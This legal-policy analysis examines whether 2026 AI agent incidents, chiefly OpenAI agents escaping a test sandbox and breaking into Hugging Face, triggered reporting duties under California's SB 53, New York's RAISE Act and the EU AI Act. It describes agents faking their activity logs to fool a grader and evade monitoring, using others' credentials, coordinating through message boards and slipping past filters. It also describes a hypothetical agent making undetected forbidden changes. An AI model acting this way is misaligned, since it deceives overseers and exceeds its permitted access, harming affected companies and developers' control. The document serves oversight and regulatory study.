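Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require someone to be hurt, so whether these cases must be reported depends on the deception clause. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the Hugging Face breach against each part of that clause soon after OpenAI's first disclosure. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but pointed out that the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody had yet said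 whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

METR's finding about the logs makes this part of the clause easier to satisfy. A false entry in an agent's own activity log is likely to mislead OpenAI, because OpenAI's staff and monitoring programs are the likely readers. Breaking out of an isolated environment is disobedience, but an agent can do it without misleading anyone. Using someone else's credentials does mislead, but it misled Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The clause also doesn't require most of the agents to have faked their logs, so it would be enough for this element if a few of the 700 did so to avoid OpenAI's monitoring.

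On the other side, Küsters makes a respectable case in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, based on OpenAI's conference presentation, that concealment wasn't the main problem. Parts of the agents' records suggested that they recognised their actions as illegitimate, but OpenAI struggled to pick out those passages among millions. One agent reasoned, in text that OpenAI could read, that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", which suggests it wasn't trying very hard to deceive its developer.

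The reason for the false entries matters too. OpenAI says most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task but believed the grading program would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. Faking a log to satisfy that program arguably subverts the developer's "monitoring", since the developer relies on the grade to learn what the model can do. But it might also be ordinary cheating on a test, which the Legislature probably didn't have in mind.

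The other three cases are weaker on this element. Anthropic's models attacked real companies in tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly, so the models may have mistaken those companies for part of the exercise. If so, they made a serious mistake about the target but didn't deceive Anthropic. If the agent in the Medicare case misled the portal about who it was, it deceived the Australian government, but the clause covers only deception of the developer. The September case depends on how the agent got past the limits. Finding a gap in a filter isn't deceptive, but disguising a request so that the filter lets it through could be.

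### Was the cyber test "designed to elicit this behavior"?

SB 53 exempts deception within an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED and Mission Local both omit this condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". It also leaves out the deception clause, describing reportable incidents as only those that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. Mission Local mentions deceptive behaviour but says the requirements cover incidents "outside of an evaluation".

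On the literal reading, "this behavior" means using deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls. The July test, ExploitGym, asks a model to find and use flaws in software. OpenAI wanted the agents to hack only the target it had supplied, and it described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Arnold and Llerena also think this element is arguably met, because the test was not designed around an attack on a real company.

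The exemption could also be read to cover this incident, because hacking consists largely of getting round controls, sometimes by deceit. On this reading, a developer that tests for offensive skill has designed the test to elicit whatever tricks come with it. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see how far the models would go, and they went further than it expected. But the same argument would exempt almost anything a model did during a hacking test, including lying to staff for a month. It would also let a developer avoid reports by testing continuously. The exemption makes most sense as protection for ordinary test results, which don't usually involve breaking into somebody else's servers.

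According to OpenAI, agents left each other messages and reached the internet in May and June, while the company was training the models. The exemption covers only evaluations, so conduct during that period probably falls outside it even on the broad reading. If agents deceived OpenAI during that period, the company couldn't claim the exemption by pointing to ExploitGym. The September event also happened during training.

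The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's tests, which were also about cybersecurity, but the exemption matters there only if the models deceived Anthropic. In the Medicare case, the exemption probably doesn't apply, because a developer is very unlikely to use a real government portal to test whether its model deceives the developer.

### Greater catastrophic risk when nobody is hurt

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to satisfy. The Hugging Face breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of the deaths and billion-dollar damage in the definition. They add that autonomous hacking skill raises the potential consequences of agents' actions, but so do most improvements in capability, and if greater skill were enough, every new model would satisfy the condition.

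But the clause requires the deception to "demonstrate" an increase in risk, and an event can be strong evidence about risk without hurting anyone. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model is disposed to hide a break-in whenever hiding it would help. A model with that disposition would hide a break-in in half of all large test campaigns, and a model without it would produce something that looked the same in one campaign in 1,000. After one such case, the chance that the model has the disposition rises from 2% to about 91% (0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00098)). If a model with the disposition has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a model without it has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the developer's estimate of the yearly risk rises more than fortyfold, from about 0.02% to 0.9%.

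A sceptic can dispute the inputs, and real developers rarely have such numbers. The test is whether the risk increased materially, and it sets no minimum level, so an increase to 0.9% can meet it even if 0.9% is still low.

OpenAI's own description of the July incident helps the case for reporting it. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents, without proper safeguards, can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Catastrophic risk under SB 53 includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The July agents did both on a small scale. It would be odd for a company to publicly describe an event as evidence of danger and then tell the state that it demonstrated no increase in risk.

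Still, OpenAI could reasonably disagree. The clause requires the *manner* of the deception to demonstrate the risk. Most of the alarm about the July incident concerned the agents' skill and their cooperation, and OpenAI could say that the faked logs added little to either. It could also say that the behaviour came from unusual conditions that ordinary use, such as help with a spreadsheet, doesn't reproduce. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that put in the most reasoning effort drove most of the activity.

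That reply would be stronger if the behaviour had first appeared in the test. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Training rewarded some of this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the model's propensity to use similar techniques later. Behaviour learned in training could also appear outside the test. Customers also give agents nearly impossible tasks, as in the earlier example where the software agent's rate of forbidden changes rose to 3%.

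For the September event, the best evidence of increased risk is that OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. But querying a chatbot is a very minor use of unauthorised internet access, and a company may pause because it doesn't yet know what the event means. If courts treated a pause as an admission of increased risk, developers would have a reason not to pause.

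The case for reporting the Hugging Face incident in California is therefore reasonable but not conclusive. It depends on the faked logs, which became public only on 26 August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their review. A developer in OpenAI's position would have lost little by filing a report anyway.

### When did OpenAI discover it?

California allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York will allow 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, but the people leading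 it didn't understand what the board was for.

The table gives the deadline that would follow from each possible date of discovery, assuming that the conduct qualified at all.

| What OpenAI knew | When | California | New York, if in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent had used the message board and the internet | 31 May at the latest | 15 June | 3 June |
| Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |
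| Agents had faked parts of their logs | 26 August at the latest | 10 September | 29 August |

The reporting deadline for the break-in can't run from the May date, because the break-in hadn't happened yet. The May date could matter only if the earlier conduct was itself deceptive and dangerous enough to report, and nothing OpenAI has published about that month clearly meets both conditions. The July and August dates are more realistic. OpenAI could say that it had no reason to consider the deception clause until it knew about the logs. An official could answer that OpenAI knew enough by 20 July to investigate.

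New York's wording would be harder on a developer that overlooks warning signs, because it depends on whether what the developer had learned established a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. California's word, "discovering", would be more lenient toward a company that had the evidence but misunderstood it.

The outside review doesn't settle when OpenAI knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated the problem.

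The same question applies to Anthropic's tests, over a longer period. The earliest test was in April and the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, but a deadline would run only from the day its staff learned what had happened.

New York's act would also be difficult to apply because it covers only models with some connection to the state. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably qualify through its customers there. The internal research model that did most of the damage in July would qualify only if some of its development or computing took place in New York, so it might have fallen outside the act.

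### Is a model under test on the EU market?

European lawyers have mostly argued about whether the AI Act applied to these tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models before a developer places them on the market or puts them into service. Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes that the July incident "likely falls outside" the reporting rules because the model was unreleased, the test was internal and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market.

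There are three answers to this, and they don't depend on each other.

- GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary from a European small-business association, points out that Sol is a released product available in Europe, so its provider has a duty to report serious incidents.
- Internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) this, and said it would assess each incident case by case.
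- The exemption may cover the test but not the escape. Article 2(8) doesn't protect testing in real-world conditions, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

The argument from Sol is the easiest to apply, because it doesn't stretch the meaning of any word in the Act. But OpenAI says that the research model's agents "drove the principal compromise" and that Sol's agents reproduced one attack and copied some data. If the duty covers only what the released model did, the reportable incident is much smaller than the one in the headlines and may not include a serious harm. The Act's definition does cover harm to which a system leads "indirectly", so a provider can't exclude everything another model did. The argument wouldn't apply at all, though, to a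 future incident in which a company was testing only unreleased models.

Under the Commission's argument, the rules would cover that company, but with less legal certainty. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". If internal testing counted as placing a model on the market, it would also be unclear when the other duties began. Signatories must finish a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market, which would be impossible if testing the model already counted as placing it there.

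The argument about the escape is the most appealing in terms of purpose but harder to fit to the text. The exception for real-world testing reads naturally as covering tests that a developer plans to run in the real world, and OpenAI planned to keep its test out of the real world. But the exemption covers an activity, and it's hard to describe several days inside another company's servers as research, testing or development by OpenAI.

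Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. That seems right on the question of whether the model was on the market, since this incident happened to involve a released model.

The other cases also differ in whether the Article 2(8) exemption might apply. Anthropic's three models have to be assessed separately, and Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 would raise the same issue as Sol if Anthropic had put it on the EU market by the time of its test. The case for the exemption is clearest for the agent in the September event, because it was still in training. The exemption would be irrelevant to the Medicare case if that agent ran on a released model and was doing ordinary work.

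### Which listed harm?

A provider has to report only if one of the harms in Article 3(49) followed. Nobody suggests that the Hugging Face breach killed anyone, and a platform for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The two remaining harms are a breach of EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Serious harm to property is one possible ground for reporting. The agents took control of servers and obtained credentials, and cleaning up after them costs money. But nothing public suggests that they destroyed anything, and OpenAI describes the private data they took as limited. The Code's mention of cyberattacks also supports reporting, but it has the same weakness here as in the self-exfiltration example.

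The other limb is an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the private data included personal data about people in the EU, the access may have broken data protection law. The definition doesn't specify who must have infringed the obligation, as the earlier recruitment tool example assumed. But "private data" could also mean test questions, in which case this limb would not be met.

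Location matters more for the Medicare incident. Three of the four harms are worded without a geographical limit, so a death in Australia could count. The fourth, on fundamental rights, refers to obligations under EU law, and an agent that read Australians' records would normally breach Australian privacy law instead. Access alone doesn't disrupt infrastructure or seriously damage property, so this probably isn't a serious incident under the Act, even if most people would call it serious.

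If a provider decides that its incident did not cause these harms, the incident is a near miss, which the provider must take into account when it updates its Model Report. The research model in the July incident had no Model Report to update, because OpenAI never meant to put that model on the market. Sol's report could record Sol's part in the incident, but for the rest the AI Office would depend on what OpenAI chose to tell it.

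### What the companies told regulators

On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face breach, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. His confirmation came three days after OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, so the notification met the Code's five-day limit. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before going public, CNA reported. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", so Anthropic's contact may have been a briefing rather than a report under Article 55.

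What OpenAI reported about two other incidents is less clear. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). In the same article, dated 7 September, Regnier confirms that the Commission has received an incident report from OpenAI but declines to say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed a report about Hugging Face but not about the German site or RubyGems, a software registry that independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claims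 about attempted exploits.

The two articles are easiest to reconcile if Regnier was talking about the July report when reporters asked him about the wiki. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly. One filing and two omissions fit that reading but are weak evidence of a policy, and neither omission is clearly a breach. Filling a wiki with messages is a nuisance to its owner but may cause none of the harms the Act lists.

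The July filing doesn't prove that OpenAI thought it had a duty to report, since companies sometimes report as a precaution and OpenAI was about to publish the story anyway. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the AI Act applies at all to models that escape a test.

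California has publicly given its view of the July attack, though any filing about it isn't public. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" that triggers a report. In the remark as Mission Local quotes it, he didn't identify which element was missing. He spoke 16 days before METR published its finding about the logs. The office later told Mission Local, correctly, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but that statement doesn't address deception.

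Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

OpenAI has asked for changes to SB 53 but hasn't argued publicly that the law required a report. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a company post asking for a duty to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This closely matches what happened in July, which suggests that OpenAI thinks the current law doesn't cover such events, or at least doesn't clearly cover them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment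 report on putting SB 53 into practice, also lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

Arnold and Llerena object that the clause requires a developer to establish that its model was deceptive and that the risk rose before it owes the state a short report, when investigators often need a report to establish either. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they caused no harm, and would make deception one of several sufficient grounds for a report. Under that rule, the July case would probably have been reportable on the day OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. The September case might also have been reportable, depending on how the rule defined loss of control.

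It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic sent California anything. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the events of July, but this doesn't establish that the Office of Emergency Services was one of them. Developers submit incident reports to the office confidentially, and the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts those reports from the state's public-records law. Snow's remark suggests that the office didn't expect a report, but a company could still have filed one as a precaution.

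The contents of a filing can go to the Legislature and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office must also produce a report on the critical safety incidents reported to it. If a developer did file on any of the four events, that report may be the first public sign of the filing.

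## Who can check and enforce these duties

In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said her officials had learned of some of the year's agent incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Regulators mostly depend on developers for evidence about a model's dispositions, and developers can't provide that evidence if they haven't looked for it.

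Agent B makes an undetected forbidden change in 0.5% of ordinary runs. The table shows what could happen if its developer neglected or hid that rate. It assumes that the RAISE Act is in force and that the developer is large, has signed the Code, and relies on the agent behaving well.

| What the developer did | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Never measured the unasked rate | Hard to defend under Article 55 | No breach, unless its framework promised the measurement |
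| Ran 300 tests, saw nothing and stopped | Arguable; the Commission could test the agent itself | No breach, unless its framework promised more or it made a misleading claim based on the tests |
| Found the 0.5% rate and kept it to itself | Breaks the commitment to include the result in the Model Report | Breach if its framework made the test part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, if the silence made a public statement misleading, or if the behaviour was a reportable incident |

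### The Commission's powers

According to the US law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office says it prefers to start assessing compliance with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. The Office has had those powers since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents and other information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it has launched a tool for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026).

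Article 92 allows the Commission to run its own evaluation of the model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The developer has to give it access, for example through an API. Agent B would make about 15 forbidden changes in 3,000 ordinary runs. If each run took an hour, 45 copies of the agent could finish in three days, so computing wouldn't be the main obstacle.

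Officials would find it harder to reproduce the agent's working conditions. The 0.5% depends on the model, the monitor, the permissions and the mix of tasks, so they would need the developer's set-up and some record of what customers ask for. The agent might also recognise that it was being tested. Before the powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A European Commission Q&A page also mentions a call for tenders for technical assistance, including with evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

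Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. For Agent B, that could mean retraining the agent or requiring a person to approve its changes. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned this power on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, and said it was for "extreme cases".

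Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $2 billion in revenue, the limit would be $60 million. The Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and releasing an agent without ever checking what it does without being asked could count as negligence. But the Commission would first have to establish that Article 55 required the check, which would raise the arguments about "and/or" in the Code again.

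A developer that conceals a result is easier to penalise, because Article 101 separately allows fines for withholding requested information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. If the AI Office asked for all results on forbidden changes and the developer left out the 0.5% figure, the Commission could fine the developer without proving that the agent was dangerous.

### What signing the Code changes

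The Code is voluntary, so breaking a commitment in it isn't automatically an infringement, and any fine must be based on a breach of the Act. But a signatory that skips a test it agreed to run loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, while developers that haven't signed may receive more requests for information and access.

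Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. That should help a signatory that tested its agent carefully and still missed a problem. The article has no rule for a signatory that ignored its commitments, and the Commission could reasonably treat that as worse than never having signed.

The AI Office can ask a company that signed the Code of Practice for the evidence behind its description of its model's propensities, because the company agreed to write that description. Meta hasn't signed, so the AI Office would have to argue that Article 55 of the AI Act covers propensities before asking Meta for the same evidence.

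### What the AI Office has asked for

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

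Two of these topics could produce evidence about a model's dispositions, though none is itself a disposition. Signatories need external evaluators for loss of control, and a full answer about monitoring would show whether a developer looks for unrequested behaviour.

The questions the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November seem to be the first specifically about agents escaping control. Virkkunen told reporters that they concerned the incidents of recent months, including how many had happened and which had occurred in Europe. ECO reports that the Office also asked which models had produced the unexpected behaviour. Bot Mutiny relayed an October Euronews report that linked the earlier requests to the same incidents, but the topics Virkkunen listed that month match the general requests of August.

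To estimate a propensity, officials would need the number of test campaigns and a description of the conditions as well as the number of incidents. Three escapes would be a rate of 0.3% in 1,000 campaigns but 30% in ten. Virkkunen didn't mention the number of campaigns or the conditions. She said the Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests and that it could open investigations.

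### Penalties and whistleblowers in California

SB 53 gives California no power to evaluate a model or demand access to it. The state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The violations are failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. New York penalizes the same violations. Neither state's penalties apply to smaller frontier developers, although they also break the law if they hide a critical safety incident.

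For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.05% of that revenue and one-sixtieth of the EU maximum. The total could be larger if courts count violations separately. For example, a developer that promised 30,000 runs before each release and broke that promise for five releases might face up to $5 million in California.

The attorney general would still have to learn about the broken promise. The office could subpoena records, but it would first need a reason to, most likely a report from an employee. SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, when they make certain reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. Large developers must also provide a way to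 report anonymously within the company and send monthly updates to the person who reported.

The protection covers information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds that her company ran only 10,000 of the 30,000 test runs it had promised can report a violation without judging how dangerous the agent is. If the company never promised any runs, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the agent poses such a danger, which is hard to judge when nobody has tested it. In either case, this provision probably doesn't cover a salesperson who hears about the problem.

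From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information each year about critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. The public might learn that a model deceived its developer in 2026 without learning which model or what it did.

### New York's office and its rules

New York has set up more administrative structure than California. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, will carry out the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Deputy Director Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Large developers must file a disclosure statement through DIGIT's portal by 1 January 2027 and renew it every two years. The office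 can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or to correct false information in it.

The larger penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the text published by the New York State Senate. The developer with five broken promises could owe up to $13 million. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and private citizens can't sue under the act. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead this enforcement (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

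The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees, not only safety staff, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In September the attorney general's office urged AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Members of the public can also report incidents, but DIGIT has to review only developers' reports.

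The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The centre's reviewers could notice that a framework covers only whether an agent can evade oversight when told to. But the act doesn't give DIGIT or the centre a right of access to models, so they couldn't insist on testing Agent B.

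DIGIT's power to make rules might matter more in the long run. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, written after James announced her unit, describes the portal and guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for summaries on internal use. It mentions no proposed rule, and neither does the other legal commentary from that November.

DIGIT could probably use its rulemaking power to require developers to disclose more about model dispositions. For example, it could require a developer to publish whether it measured what its agent does without being asked and, if so, in how many runs and under what conditions. DIGIT might also define how much detail a framework needs about models circumventing oversight.

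A rule requiring developers to run propensity tests would be more vulnerable in court. DIGIT can adopt rules "to implement" the act, but the act leaves the choice of tests to developers, and its paragraph on thresholds mentions only capabilities. A developer would have a good argument that the rule created a new duty. Governor Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A kill switch would limit the effect of a bad disposition without measuring it, and requiring one might need a new law.

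### Binding developers to their own frameworks

The New York Legislature found that the main developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all provide information that is consistent and sufficient to protect the public. It therefore didn't leave frameworks to the companies. Without a statute, a company could promise in its framework to measure how often its agent tries to evade monitoring, drop the test before a launch, and face only criticism. Under both state laws, the attorney general can enforce that promise while it stays in the framework.

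These duties also give safety staff some influence inside the company. An engineer who wants three more days for testing can tell her manager that skipping the test would be illegal, and in California she can report a skipped test with legal protection.

But only companies that make promises take on this liability. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miss its 30,000 runs, its expected penalty for a first violation is $100,000, even if the state always finds out. That is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The developer may worry more about a lawsuit, which could make internal records about its agent's behaviour public. Its lawyers can remove both risks by replacing "will run 30,000 tests" with "will test as appropriate".

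The evidence fits this reply but doesn't prove it. Anthropic tied its enforceable framework to capability tiers and left its commitment to report on propensities in a voluntary policy. OpenAI published detailed alignment results for GPT-6 Astra that California law may not have required. Both companies discussed propensities where the law probably didn't bind them. They may have kept this voluntary for other reasons, such as uncertainty about whether the tests work well enough to promise in advance.

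Raising the penalty wouldn't settle the argument, because a larger fine would give companies more reason to keep their existing promises but also more reason to avoid making new ones. A minimum standard would help more. Under the Code, for example, a signatory must describe its model's propensities in the Model Report, whatever its framework promises. The Paypers reports that Illinois will require independent audits of safety compliance from 2027. An auditor could find that a developer ran only 10,000 tests after promising more, but a company that promised none would still pass unless Illinois sets a minimum for testing.

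### The case for light disclosure rules

Light rules have an advantage for dispositions because the science is young. A legislature that had fixed a list of tests in 2025 would have missed agents setting up their own message boards, and developers could have trained their models to pass those tests. Hochul made a related objection to the first RAISE Act, writing that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A general duty to prevent bad tendencies would have the same fault, since there is no agreement on which behaviours to limit or what rate is too high.

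Under light rules, readers can't compare what developers disclose. One company publishes a rate from 54,000 tasks, another publishes a sentence about low risk, and both may comply. Customers can't use these disclosures to choose the safer agent, and state officials have no power to test the agents for them.

The science of measuring propensities is young, which is a good reason to let developers choose their tests but a poor reason to let them withhold what they chose. Requiring a developer to state whether it measured unasked behaviour, and in how many runs, would take almost no effort and wouldn't write any method into law. It would also reduce the incentive to avoid measuring, because "not measured" would appear in public beside a competitor's figure of 0.05%. Some developers would respond with large numbers of easy runs, so the rule would also have to require disclosure of the test conditions.

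### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override both state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to block state AI regulation, shortly before Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and in late November 2026 New York was still preparing to enforce its act. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation was unclear and that states might move faster. The RAISE Act already lets DIGIT designate a federal standard that is equivalent to or stricter than New York's incident-reporting duty. A developer that opts to follow that standard satisfies the state duty by complying with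 it, but must send DIGIT copies of its federal reports. Failing to meet the federal standard would violate New York law.
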